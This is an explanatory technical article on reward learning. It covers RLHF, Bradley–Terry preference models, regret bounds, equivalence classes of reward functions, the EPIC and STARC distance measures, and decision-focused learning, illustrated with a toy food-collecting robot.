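# Learning human values accurately where decisions depend on them

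## The question and the ideas needed to state it

Reward learning is the branch of machine learning that estimates, from human feedback, how good different outcomes are for the people an AI system serves. Engineers use it when they cannot write the goal down. For example, nobody has a formula for a helpful answer, though most people can recognize one. The best-known use of reward learning is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which companies use to adjust large language models after their initial training. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and the language model then learns to produce answers that the second model scores highly.

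People can judge only a small part of what such a system might do, so the learned estimate will be more accurate about some situations than others. Whoever collects the feedback determines which situations those are, whether or not they think about it. One proposal is to make the estimate accurate where the system's decisions depend on it and to tolerate ignorance elsewhere. This proposal has a large technical literature behind it and a known way of failing. Stating either precisely requires a few definitions.

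### Rewards, policies and returns

The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process. In each situation, a system takes an action, collects a reward and moves to a new situation. The probabilities of the possible next situations depend only on the current situation and action. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard definitions. A *reward function* r(s, a) assigns a number to taking action a in situation s. In reward learning, that number represents how good taking that action in that situation is for the people concerned. A *policy* is a rule for what the system does in each situation, possibly with some randomness. The *return* of a policy is the total reward it is expected to collect, with later rewards counting for less. A reward t steps away is multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With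 γ = 0.99, a reward 69 steps away counts about half. Textbooks often call this total the policy's "value", but "return" avoids confusion with human values.

A reward function is a crude stand-in for human values. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert considers it effectively impossible to capture complex human values in a single reward function. In *Lecture 8* of the accompanying course, Lambert lists what the function's single number has to reflect: honesty, tone, length and taste, as well as the culture of the person giving the feedback and the interface they used. But a reward function defines exactly what makes one decision better than another, and without such a definition we can't say how much accuracy a decision needs.

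*Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues, 2021) describes a toy problem in which a robot collects food for a person on a small grid. The robot has only four moves, walls block some of the squares, and it does not know how much its user likes each of the four foods: a cherry, a pear, an apple and some corn. Two routes are worth considering. Both pass the cherry, then one goes on to the apple and the other to the corn. The pear is behind a wall. More food is always better in the paper, but in the version used here the pear is harmful. The true rewards are 1 for the cherry, −10 for the pear, 3 for the apple and 2 for the corn. Ignoring discounting, which hardly matters over four moves, the cherry-and-apple route has a return of 4 and the cherry-and-corn route a return of 3.

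Working out those returns meant asking how often each route visits each food and multiplying by what the food is worth. The same works for any policy. At step t the policy is in situation s and takes action a with some probability, so the expected reward at that step is the sum, over all pairs of situation and action, of probability times reward. Add up the steps with their discount weights, group the terms by pair instead of by step, and the result is

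return = Σ₍s,a₎ [ Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a) ] × r(s, a).

The bracket is the discounted number of visits the policy makes to that pair. It depends only on the policy and on how the world works. Everything about human wishes is in r. Multiplying the brackets by 1 − γ makes them add up to one and gives the policy's *visit distribution*, which Chen and colleagues call the occupancy distribution. The return is therefore the average reward under the visit distribution, divided by 1 − γ.

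*Regret* is the true return of the best available policy minus the true return of the policy chosen. If the robot goes for the corn, its regret is 4 − 3 = 1. Researchers who study systems that learn while acting usually add up these differences over time, as Chen and colleagues do, but the single-decision version is enough for the robot example. Because regret depends only on true returns, a robot with badly wrong beliefs about fruit has no regret if it still takes the best route.

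### Learning a reward function from comparisons

The robot could ask its user to rate each food, but with people and language models, the more common question is which of two things is better. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) did much to establish this method. Contractors watched pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, of a simulated robot or an Atari game, and chose the clip that showed the better behaviour. A neural network then learned a reward function to explain their choices. In some of the tasks, people found comparing clips easier than giving a clip an absolute score.

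The link between choices and rewards is a formula much older than neural networks. Ernst Zermelo introduced it in 1929 to estimate the strength of players in a tournament, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry formalised it in 1952, as Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, recount. The Bradley–Terry formula gives the probability that a person prefers A to B as

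P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = σ(r(A) − r(B)),

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Two equally good options get 50% each. The robot's user, for whom the apple is better than the corn by 1, would choose it 73% of the time. For the cherry against the pear the gap is 11, and the formula has the user picking the pear about once in 60,000 tries. Real people slip more often than that, and at a rate that does not shrink as the gap grows, so Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that a given answer was random.

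A *reward model* is an estimate of the reward function, fitted by finding the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. Each comparison adds a penalty of −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). The penalty is 0.69 when the model rates the two options equally, 0.31 when it gives the chosen option a 73% chance of being chosen, and 1.31 when it gives the rejected option a 73% chance. Training adjusts the network to reduce the total penalty. The formula is still used today. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) uses it both to train reward models and to simulate the people who give the feedback.

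Comparisons reveal only differences in reward, so adding 5 to every food's reward changes no choice probability. This is harmless for the robot because each route collects two foods and both returns rise by 10. It would not be harmless if one route collected more items than another. Chen and colleagues point out that, for a language model, the constant that comparisons leave undetermined can vary from one prompt to the next. The formula also assumes that preferences line up on a single scale. Four foods form six pairs, whose choice probabilities could in principle take any values, but the formula has only three free numbers to reproduce them. No scores can represent someone who prefers apples to corn, corn to cherries and cherries to apples, and Fang and colleagues treat such cycles as a basic limitation of the model.

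A trained network also produces a score for everything, including things nobody has compared. Reward models are trained for this purpose, since one that could score only the answers people had already judged would be useless. But a network trained only on apples and corn will still output a number for the pear, with no sign that the number is a guess.

Finally, the penalty weights every recorded comparison equally, regardless of how much depends on it. Training therefore makes the reward model good at predicting preferences, but its users care about the quality of the resulting policy. Lambert calls this an "objective mismatch."

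### Why feedback is scarce

A system trained by reinforcement may need thousands of hours of experience. Christiano and colleagues learned a reward function so that people would not have to watch all of it. Their contractors gave feedback on less than 1% of the system's interactions, averaging three to five seconds per comparison and between half an hour and five hours per task.

Few questions about a language model's answers take only five seconds to settle. Checking a legal argument, for example, means reading it and perhaps looking up the cases. In October 2026 recruiters were advertising $400 an hour for attorneys to teach and grade AI models, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). At that rate, 200,000 comparisons taking five minutes each would cost about $6.7 million. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) describes the same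 problem in medicine, where a label may require expert knowledge and careful judgement, and pressure to produce more labels can make them worse. Ordinary feedback is not cheap either. Lambert describes a six-week contract of about $500,000 as a small one, and expects buyers to throw away a good share of the early batches. More money does not fully solve the problem, because the firms that supply the data have a limited number of people to organise.

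Many teams replace some human judgements with judgements from other AI models, though Lambert notes that the balance between the two in the latest models is not public. When the aim is to learn what people want, however, human answers are still what has to be predicted, so it makes sense to look for ways to learn more from each one. Asghari and colleagues trained a language model of nine billion parameters with an algorithm that updates the reward model as answers arrive and uses the reward model's uncertainty to help choose which responses to compare. With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, it did as well as a conventional procedure with 200,000. At the lawyer's rate, that would cut the cost from $6.7 million to under $670,000. The comparisons came from a larger AI model trained on real human feedback rather than from people, so it is less certain how much would be saved with real people. Choosing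 better comparisons also accounts for only part of the saving, because the algorithm changes how the language model learns as well.

### Two questions instead of four

The robot's situation is a small example of this. It doesn't know the rewards for four foods, and each question is some trouble for its user. The obvious plan is to ask about all four and learn the reward function equally well everywhere.

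Half of those questions are unnecessary for choosing between the two routes. Both routes visit the cherry once, so its reward cancels when we subtract one route's total reward from the other's. Neither route visits the pear, so its reward is multiplied by zero. The difference is the apple's reward minus the corn's, so the better route is the same whether the user loves or hates cherries. Two questions, one about the apple and one about the corn, are therefore enough, and if the user answers reliably, a single comparison of the two would do. Lindner and colleagues built a method for choosing questions on this observation.

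The robot asks its two questions and learns that the apple is worth 3 and the corn 2. For the other two foods, it keeps its model's original estimates. Suppose these are 1 for the cherry, which happens to be right, and 4 for the pear, which is wrong by 14. The robot takes the cherry and the apple, collects 4, and has no regret, and it will never experience anything that shows its model is wrong about pears.

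Now somebody removes the wall. A new route opens, past the pear and on to the apple.

| Route | Return according to the robot's model | True return |
|---|---|---|
| Cherry and apple | 1 + 3 = 4 | 4 |
| Cherry and corn | 1 + 2 = 3 | 3 |
| Pear and apple (wall removed) | 4 + 3 = 7 | −10 + 3 = −7 |

The robot's model is perfectly accurate everywhere the robot has been. But when the robot takes the new route, it expects 7 and gets −7. The best route is still worth 4, so the robot's regret is 11.

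The same subtraction explains what happened. When the old favourite is compared with the new route, the apple now cancels, so the choice depends on how the pear compares with the cherry. The robot had good reason not to ask about those two foods when it made its first decision, so the questions it did ask, though right for that decision, didn't help with the next one.

It also mattered that the guess was too high. If the model had scored the pear at 0, it would still have been off by 10, but the new route would have looked worth 3 and the robot would have stayed on the old one. *Which Rewards Matter?* (Chaudhari, Thomas and colleagues, 2025) fills in unknown rewards with zero in its experiments, a rule that would have kept this robot safe. But a robot that scores unfamiliar food at zero will also walk past a pear its user would have loved. Still, an underestimate, unlike an overestimate,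 doesn't draw the robot to where its model is inaccurate.

### The claims to be tested

The example suggests that feedback should go where decisions depend on it. It also suggests that concentrating feedback there leaves errors elsewhere, which affect later decisions.

Studies of problems larger than a fruit grid provide some evidence for the claim about where feedback should go. Chaudhari and colleagues asked which situations to label when only a few can be labeled, and examined the selections that produced the best policies. The rewards that mattered were along the best routes and in places from which a system that had strayed could get back. "Where decisions depend on it" therefore has to include situations a good policy doesn't normally visit. They also found that picking situations at random did surprisingly well in some problems, where rarely visited situations were worth knowing about.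 For language models, *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) compared two ways of predicting which reward model would produce the better language model. A reward model's accuracy on the prompts used in training predicted this much better than its accuracy on a public benchmark of other prompts. General accuracy, at least as that benchmark measures it, was a poor guide to the result.

In the fruit example, the remaining errors mattered only once somebody took down a wall. Changes like that, to the task or to the world, can put a system in situations where its reward model is poor. Training can do the same without any outside change. It shifts the policy towards answers the reward model scores highly, so the answers at the end of training differ from the ones people judged at the start. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) calls this a "policy-induced distribution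 shift". If the reward model overrates some kind of answer that people seldom saw, training will produce more of it.

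## What kind of accuracy a good decision needs

The robot's model was wrong about the pear by 14. That error did no harm while the wall stood but caused a loss of 11 after somebody took it down, so the size of an error is a poor guide to the harm it does. The harm depends on both the error and where the policies take the robot, and a short derivation shows how the two combine.

### From errors to regret

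Let r be the true reward function and r̂ the reward model. Let d*(s, a) be the discounted number of visits that the truly best policy makes to situation s and action a. Let d̂(s, a) be the same count for the policy that is best according to r̂, which is the policy the system follows. A policy's return is the sum of its visits times the rewards, so

regret = Σ₍s,a₎ d* r − Σ₍s,a₎ d̂ r = Σ₍s,a₎ (d* − d̂) r.

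The reward model enters through the system's reason for choosing its policy, which is that no other policy has a higher return under r̂. The truly best policy therefore can't have a higher one either:

Σ₍s,a₎ (d* − d̂) r̂ ≤ 0.

Subtracting a number that is zero or negative can't make a total smaller. Subtracting this line from the one above gives

regret ≤ Σ₍s,a₎ (d* − d̂)(r − r̂).

*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) uses the same subtraction in one of its proofs. The gap between the two sides of the inequality is how much higher the model scores its own choice than the alternative. Subtracting that gap from the right-hand side makes the two sides equal.

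With the wall gone, the best route is still the cherry and the apple, but the robot takes the pear and the apple. The difference in visits is +1 for the cherry, −1 for the pear and 0 for the other two foods. The error r − r̂ is 0 for the cherry and −10 − 4 = −14 for the pear, so the sum is (−1) × (−14) = 14. Under the model, the robot's route scores 7 − 4 = 3 more than the best route, so the regret is 14 − 3 = 11.

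The inequality also bounds regret when every reward is learned to the same accuracy. Each policy's discounted visits add up to 1/(1 − γ), so if no reward is off by more than ε, regret is at most 2ε/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, that bound is 200ε, so keeping regret below 1 this way means learning every reward to within 0.005, even though much of that precision doesn't affect the decision.

### Which errors do harm

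An error drops out of the sum wherever both policies go equally often, because d* − d̂ is zero there. Errors about the cherry and the pear dropped out in the robot's first choice, and errors about the apple and the corn drop out once the wall is gone.

Where the policies do differ, the direction of the error matters. Overestimates add to the sum only in places the chosen policy visits more than the best one, where d* − d̂ is negative, and underestimates add to it only in places the best policy visits more. If the model scores the corn at 4 instead of 2, or the apple at 1 instead of 3, the robot goes for the corn and has a regret of 1. A model that scores the corn at −50, or the apple at 50, is far less accurate but causes no regret, because its errors make the right choice look even better. Pessimism, which means choosing the policy with the best worst-case return that the evidence allows,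 guards against overestimates.

An error is harmful only if it is also large enough to reverse the order of two policies. The apple route's return is higher by 1, so the model can undervalue the apple and overvalue the other food by almost half a point each and still pick the apple. If the apple were worth 30, each error could be almost 14 points. Fine precision is needed only to choose between policies with similar returns, where a wrong choice reduces the return only slightly.

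Checking the model only where the system actually goes can miss errors that lead to bad decisions. Suppose the robot's model is right about the cherry and the corn but scores the apple at 1.5. The robot takes the cherry and the corn, expects a return of 3 and gets exactly 3. It can repeat this forever, with a regret of 1 each time, and never discover the error, because the error is on the route it doesn't take. Unlike overestimates, which lead a system to feedback that can correct them, underestimates keep it away from that feedback.

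So the model also has to be accurate along the best route, but nobody knows which route that is before they know the rewards. In practice, the model has to be accurate for every policy that could still be the best. Lindner and colleagues call these policies plausibly optimal, and the set shrinks as answers come in.

### The best policy, or the ranking of all of them

The inequality concerns one decision, but a designer may want the model to be right about more than that. Researchers make this demand precise by specifying which reward functions count as interchangeable. Two reward functions are *behaviourally equivalent* for a set of tasks if they lead to the same behaviour in all of them. The larger the set, or the more of the behaviour that has to match, the fewer errors the model can contain.

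The weakest useful demand is that the model should have the same best policies as the true reward function in one particular task. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out exactly which changes to a reward function meet it. They let the reward depend on the next situation s′ as well as on s and a. To make such a change, pick any function ψ that assigns a number to each situation, and treat ψ(s) as the highest return obtainable from s. Then choose new rewards so that

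E[r̂(s, a, s′) + γψ(s′)] ≤ ψ(s), with equality exactly when a is a best action under r.

Here E is the average over the situations that the action might lead to. Every action that was best reaches the target ψ(s), and every other action falls short of it, no matter by how much. Skalse and colleagues call this an *optimality-preserving transformation*, and they prove that two reward functions share their best policies in a task only if such a transformation turns the first into the second. It allows enormous errors, such as the corn's reward dropping from 2 to −1000 on the robot's original grid.

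They also asked how much someone could infer about the rewards from seeing only the places the best policy visits. Rewards elsewhere can vary greatly, but they can't be so high that a different policy would be better. The reward for the pear behind the wall could take any value only because no policy could reach the pear.

One reason to want the model to get more right than which policy is best is that training often stops short of that policy. The derivation above used only the fact that the model rates the chosen policy at least as high as the one it is compared with, so it holds for any such pair. If training ends at the policy the model ranks tenth, the outcome depends on how the model rates policies further down the list. For this reason, Skalse and colleagues suggest that it may be prudent to get the whole ranking right.

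The other reason is that the best policy may become unavailable. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a user who prefers A to B and B to C, and a system that has learned to prefer A to C and C to B. The system goes to A while it can, but if A is out of reach it goes to C, the worst of the three. The same can happen on the grid without its wall. Suppose a model has every food right except the corn, which it scores at −20. It still ranks the cherry-and-apple route highest. If somebody blocks the path from the cherry to the apple, the model rates the cherry-and-corn route at −19 and the pear-and-apple route at −7. The robot heads for the pear and gets a return of −7, when the cherry-and-corn route would have given it 3.

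### Changes that leave the ranking alone

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) proved that two reward functions rank all policies in a task the same way if and only if a combination of three changes turns one into the other.

*Positive scaling* multiplies every reward by the same positive number. Doubling the rewards of all four foods doubles every return and changes no comparison.

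*Potential shaping* assigns a number Φ(s), called a potential, to each situation and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Along any path, successive additions cancel. The first step adds γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀), the second, discounted once, adds γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁), and so on, until only −Φ(s₀) is left. That term depends only on where the system starts, so every policy's return shifts by the same amount. Without discounting, for example, shaping could add 5 to a robot's reward for entering a certain square and subtract 5 for leaving it. Engineers use shaping to speed up training, for example by rewarding each step towards a goal as well as the arrival. The new reward function can look nothing like the original but still ranks policies identically.

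Shaping accounts for a large share of the errors that don't matter. If rewards depend only on situation and action, a world with 100 situations and 4 actions has 400 rewards. A shaping potential has one free number per situation, so a model can be wrong in 100 of the 400 dimensions without changing how any two policies compare.

The remaining change moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping the action's average reward the same. Skalse and Abate call this S′-redistribution. It doesn't affect returns, because they depend only on that average. Suppose a robot crossing a yard stays dry nine times in ten and gets wet otherwise, and the true reward is 1 either way. A model that gives 2 for dry and −8 for wet has the same average, 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 8 = 1, and ranks every policy correctly. If the weather changes so that the robot gets wet half the time, the model's average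 falls to −3 while the true average stays at 1.

This is an instance of a general result from Skalse and colleagues. If an action's outcome probabilities change, a model that ranked policies perfectly under the old probabilities can assign the action any average reward under the new ones. No amount of watching someone act under the old probabilities can rule this out. The result holds only if the reward can depend on the outcome, and not just on the situation and the action.

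Some changes to a task don't affect a correct ranking of policies. Skalse and Abate (2024) note in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the ranking stays correct when only the starting point moves, provided every situation was already reachable. Removing a route is also harmless, because the remaining policies keep their order. Adding a route can cause errors, even if the model ranked all the earlier policies correctly. The robot's original model did so for every policy on the original grid, including those that wandered about and collected nothing, but it still led the robot to the pear when a new route opened.

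### Being right in every task

The strongest demand is that the model should lead to the best policies whatever the task turns out to be. Gleave and colleagues illustrate how much this adds with two reward functions, Path and Cliff, on a grid of nine squares. If every move goes where the system intends, both have the same best policy, which is to follow the middle row, so nobody could tell them apart by watching a system in those conditions. If the floor is slippery, the best policy for Cliff is to take the top row instead, accepting a penalty of 1 to avoid the risk of falling off a cliff, which carries a penalty of 4.

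Amin and colleagues state clearly how accurately a person's values must be known to choose well across different tasks. They represent the person's lasting wishes as θ, a reward for each situation that applies in everything the person does. Each task adds its own known reward. For a self-driving car, the task might be to park, while θ covers courtesy to pedestrians and other drivers. Tasks can also differ in their starting point and in how the world responds to actions. In Proposition 1, they state that two candidates θ and θ′ have the same best policies in all such tasks if and only if they differ by the same constant in every situation.

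Adding a constant to θ doesn't change which policies are best, because every policy's visit distribution sums to one, so all policies gain the same amount. For the other direction, suppose the difference between θ and θ′ is not constant and the task adds a reward of −θ′. Somebody with wishes θ′ is then indifferent between all policies, since every situation is worth zero in total. For somebody with wishes θ, at least one situation i is worth less than another situation j. In a world where the system can stay at i or move to j for good, staying is a mistake under θ but not under θ′, so the best policies differ.

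This result excludes shaping because a reward attached to a single situation can't include a term for the next one. It excludes scaling because of the added task rewards. Suppose the robot's model doubles the reward of every food. On the grid alone, the robot's best choice stays the same. But if a task adds 1.5 to the reward for corn, the corn's true total is 3.5, which is more than the apple's 3, while the model gives the corn 5.5 and the apple 6, so the robot wrongly prefers the apple. When a system has to weigh people's wishes against something measured on a fixed scale, the size of the rewards matters as well as their order.

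| What has to be right | Changes to the rewards that leave it right | Example on the original grid |
|---|---|---|
| The best policies in one task | Optimality-preserving transformations | The corn falls from 2 to −1000 |
| The ranking of all policies in one task | Positive scaling, potential shaping, S′-redistribution | Every food's reward doubles |
| The best policies in every task, with added task rewards | A constant, for rewards attached to situations | Every square gains 5, including the empty ones |

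If no task rewards are added and rewards may depend on the next situation, scaling and shaping are again harmless in every world, but they are not quite the only harmless changes. Skalse and Abate give an example in which only one action, available in only one situation, earns any reward. One reward function gives 1 for that action if the system stays in the same situation and 0.5 if it moves to another, and a second function swaps the two amounts. However the world works, both functions rank policies by how often each policy takes that action, yet no scaling or shaping turns one function into the other.

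Learning values accurately enough for every task takes many demonstrations unless somebody chooses the tasks well. Amin and colleagues study inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system learns what a person values by watching what they do. If the system can design the tasks, it can use a single task to offer the person a choice in every situation between staying put and leaving for a place of known reward. After each demonstration, it can adjust the task's rewards so that the next demonstration halves the remaining uncertainty. When the true rewards lie between −1 and 1, seven demonstrations locate all of them to within 0.01, however many situations there are. But each demonstration has to show the right choice in every situation, so the person's work still grows with the number of situations.

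Suppose the system doesn't control the order in which tasks arrive, and the person corrects it only when its proposed policy falls short by more than some tolerance ε. By the regret inequality, each correction means that the model is wrong about some situation that the system's policy and the person's visit at different rates. The algorithm then discards the candidates that disagree with the correction. Amin and colleagues show that the person will need to make at most 2d(d + 1) ln(4√d/ε) corrections, where d is one less than the number of situations. For 101 situations and a tolerance of 0.1, that is about 121,000. The true worst case may be much lower, but they also prove that it grows at least in proportion to d for any method. If the same task comes back every day, the system can copy a single demonstration and make no more mistakes, even though it still doesn't know most of what the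 person wants.

### Measuring how far apart two reward functions are

Few learned models are exactly equivalent to the true reward function, so researchers also want to know how close a model comes. The obvious measure, the square root of the summed squared errors, doesn't reliably show which models lead to good decisions. In the food example, the model that doubles every reward is 10.7 away from the true reward function but causes no regret on the grid. A model that is right except for scoring the apple at 2.4 and the corn at 2.6 is only 0.85 away but leads to the wrong route.

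Gleave and colleagues proposed a distance that ignores harmless differences, the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, or EPIC. It has two steps. The first removes any potential shaping by replacing the reward function with

C(r)(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + E[γ r(s′, A, S′) − r(s, A, S′) − γ r(S, A, S′)],

where A is a random action and S and S′ are random situations. Raising the potential of s lowers the first term, but it lowers the average subtracted for s by the same amount, so the two changes cancel. The other terms cancel the potential of s′ and any constant shift in the same way. The second step computes the correlation ρ between the two resulting functions and turns it into a distance, √((1 − ρ)/2). Correlation is unaffected by positive scaling, so equivalent reward functions are at distance 0 and opposite ones at distance 1.

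A correlation is an average over cases, so someone has to choose how much weight each case gets. EPIC sets these weights with a *coverage distribution*, which assigns a probability to each possible move. If the distribution leaves out a situation, the reward there has no effect on the distance.

The same choice appears in the guarantee that Gleave and colleagues prove. Regret is at most the EPIC distance times 16K‖r‖/(1 − γ), where ‖r‖ measures the overall size of the rewards and K measures how badly the coverage distribution under-represents the moves that matter. If either the true best policy or the model's best policy makes some move half the time at some step, and the coverage distribution gives that move a probability of 0.001, K is at least 500. The bound is tightest when coverage resembles the visits of those two policies, which also appear in the regret inequality, but nobody knows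 them in advance. Spreading coverage evenly over all moves is safe but makes the guarantee very weak. With 100 situations and 4 actions, K can reach 40,000, and with γ = 0.99 the bound is then 64 million times the distance times ‖r‖.

Gleave and colleagues also tested different choices of coverage in a simulated maze where a point has to move around a wall to reach a goal. They compared the true reward with learned models and with Mirage, a reward function they designed to score misleadingly well on the measure. Mirage is identical to the true reward except near one spot on the far side of the wall, where it gives a higher reward than at the goal. Coverage came from a policy that moves at random, an expert policy that goes to the goal, or a mixture of the two.

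| Reward function | Distance × 1000, random coverage | Distance × 1000, expert coverage | Distance × 1000, mixed coverage | True return of the policy trained on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The true reward | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.04 | −5.19 |
| Learned from reward labels | 35.8 | 33.7 | 26.1 | −5.47 |
| Learned from comparisons | 68.7 | 100 | 56.8 | −5.57 |
| Mirage | 17.0 | 0.05 | 397 | −30.4 |

With expert coverage, Mirage can't be distinguished from the truth because, as in the pear example, its error is in a place the expert never visits. With random coverage, it looks better than both learned models in the table, even though training on it leads to a return of −30.4. The choice of coverage made much less difference for the learned models. Their distances varied by less than a factor of two, and models with low distances also led to good returns in a second maze with the wall in a different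 position. So coverage matters most when a large error is confined to a small place, and training a policy on the model is likely to find that kind of error.

Wide coverage can make a good model look bad. EPIC's first step pairs situations at random, including pairs where no move leads from one to the other. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that this tests a learned model on impossible moves, which are outside its training data and which it scores inaccurately.

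Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, take a different approach and build the distance around one particular world. Their preferred version replaces the reward for an action by

E[r(s, a, s′) + γW(s′)] − W(s),

where W(s) is the return that some fixed policy, such as one that acts at random, would collect from s. This is how much better or worse the action is than what that policy does on average, and it removes both shaping and S′-redistribution. Dividing the result by its overall size removes scaling, and what remains can be compared directly.

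STARC distances bound the worst-case loss from above and below. If the model ranks any two policies in the wrong order, the return lost by following it is at most a constant times the distance times the range of returns available in that world. For some pair, the loss is at least a smaller constant times the same quantity. A small distance is therefore sufficient and necessary for a small worst-case loss, and the distance is zero exactly when the rankings agree. EPIC has no such guarantee, because its bound grows with the size of the rewards and not with the range of returns. On the robot's original grid, the unreachable pear brings the size of the rewards to 10.7, while the two routes differ by 1.

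In 49,152 comparisons of reward functions in small random worlds, STARC's correlation with regret was 0.856 and EPIC's was 0.778. The distance is harder to measure in larger worlds, where it has to be estimated from samples. For a simulated robot arm, the estimated distance between the true reward and a version changed only by shaping was 0.90 on a scale from 0 to 2, when the correct distance is 0. The estimates still ranked the reward functions correctly.

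STARC needs a specified world instead of a coverage distribution. The distance gives the pear no weight when computed for the grid with its wall, but a great deal when computed for the grid without it. Skalse and colleagues don't see this as a serious limitation because one can use the world where the system will operate, which is reasonable if somebody knows what that world will be.

### Accurate enough for which decisions

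Whether a model of human values is accurate enough depends on the decisions it is for. Skalse and colleagues define this formally in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation*. They treat the intended use as a function g that takes a reward function and returns what the user wants from it, such as a best policy in a given world. A model r̂ is good enough if g(r̂) = g(r), where r is the true reward function. A source of feedback is good enough if every reward function that fits the feedback gives the same value of g. By this test, unlimited data from most kinds of feedback is enough to find a best policy in one fixed world.

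The exception is surprising because comparisons from a person who never makes mistakes can be insufficient, while comparisons from a person who errs as the Bradley–Terry formula describes are sufficient. A person who never makes mistakes always picks the apple over the corn and the corn over the cherry, whether the apple is worth 3 or 300. Those picks are enough to decide between single foods, but not between the corn and a gamble that gives the apple one time in four and the cherry otherwise. The gamble is worth 1.5 if the apple is worth 3, and about 76 if the apple is worth 300. If a person errs more often when two foods are close in value, their errors also show how far apart the values are. This advantage depends on people erring exactly as the formula describes.

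*A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues, 2024) lets the designer specify what kind of accuracy is needed. The designer supplies a measure of how well two reward functions agree, such as the EPIC distance or agreement on how to rank a set of behaviours, and the method selects questions that improve the expected agreement. For measures that compare behaviours, the designer also supplies the behaviours, which should represent the setting where the system will work. If people answer questions about a simulator but the system will run on a real robot, the behaviours should come from the real robot.

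Knowing whether the apple is better than the corn is enough for the food-collecting robot only if the designer names just the two original routes. If the robot may face any arrangement of walls, with other rewards added, it has to learn what each of the four foods is worth relative to an empty square.

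## Decision-focused learning: training a model on the decisions it leads to

*Decision-focused learning* tries to train a model to avoid the errors that harm decisions and tolerate the rest. Much of it comes from operations research, the study of how to plan things like deliveries, stock levels and investments, where people can often check predictions against the true answer later. For example, a delivery company that predicts tonight's traffic can find out tomorrow how long each road took. There is no such check on predictions of what people truly value, which limits how much of the method carries over to reward learning.

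### Predicting and then optimising

The standard method has two stages. First, a model learns to predict unknown quantities, such as the travel time on every road given the hour and the weather, by minimizing squared error. Then a solver finds the best route, assuming the predictions are correct. RLHF has the same two stages, with a reward model in place of the traffic model and reinforcement learning in place of the solver. In both cases, the predictor is trained without regard to the decision that follows.

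Elmachtoub and Grigas (2017), in *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"*, kept the two stages but trained the predictor on the quality of the resulting decision. Write c for the list of true costs, ĉ for the predicted costs, and w for a decision, given as a list of how much it uses of each item. The true cost of the decision is c·w, the sum of each cost times its amount. If w*(c) is the cheapest decision when the costs are c, the *decision loss* is

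L(ĉ, c) = c·w*(ĉ) − c·w*(c).

This is regret, with costs instead of rewards. For a policy, the visits serve as w and the negative rewards as c.

A model that predicts zero for every cost makes all decisions look equally good. If the loss assumed that the solver then picked the decision that is best under the true costs, this useless model would score perfectly. Elmachtoub and Grigas therefore assume that the solver picks the worst of the tied decisions.

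Suppose two routes take 10 and 11 minutes. Model A predicts 11.2 and 10.8. Its squared error is only 1.2² + 0.2² = 1.48, but the solver picks the slower route and loses a minute. Model B predicts 15 and 20. Its squared error is 5² + 9² = 106, but the solver picks the faster route.

If we add a third route with a known cost of 13, model B still ranks the original two routes correctly, but it overestimates both costs so much that the solver chooses the new route, with a regret of 3. Model A predicts costs below 13 for both original routes, so its regret is still 1.

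| Model | Predictions | Squared error | Decision loss, two routes | Decision loss, three routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11.2 and 10.8 | 1.48 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 15 and 20 | 106 | 0 | 3 |

With two routes, the decision loss depends only on which predicted cost is lower, so a model can minimise it without getting the level of the costs right. A route with a known cost of 13 makes the level matter, as the added task rewards did in the previous section. If the designer had included such a route in the training decisions, the loss would have penalised Model B. Decision-focused training makes a model accurate for the decisions it trains on, but the model can fail when the objective changes.

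Elmachtoub and Grigas give a similar example with data. The costs of two roads depend on a single feature and follow curves that straight lines can't match. Lines fitted to the 20 data points by least squares stay close to the data but cross in the wrong place, so the solver picks the wrong road for a range of feature values. Lines trained on the decision loss look nothing like the data but lead to the right choice at all 20 points. Many pairs of lines do equally well, as long as they cross at a feature value between 0.8 and 0.9. The paper suggests mixing the two losses to get less odd-looking predictions.

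### Getting a gradient

Neural networks learn by gradient descent, which calculates how the loss would change if each prediction moved slightly, then moves the predictions in the direction that lowers the loss. Small moves usually don't change the decision loss. If Model A's prediction for the better route falls from 11.2 to 11.1, the solver still takes the worse route and the loss is still 1. The loss jumps to 0 only when the prediction drops below 10.8. The gradient is zero on both sides of that jump and undefined at it.

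The same happens in any problem where costs add up linearly. The best decision is at a corner of the set of possible decisions, and it changes only when the predictions change enough to make another corner look better.

One remedy is to train on a *surrogate*, a different loss that has a useful gradient and is low when the decision loss is low. Elmachtoub and Grigas derived one called SPO+:

L₊(ĉ, c) = max over w of [(c − 2ĉ)·w] + 2ĉ·w*(c) − c·w*(c).

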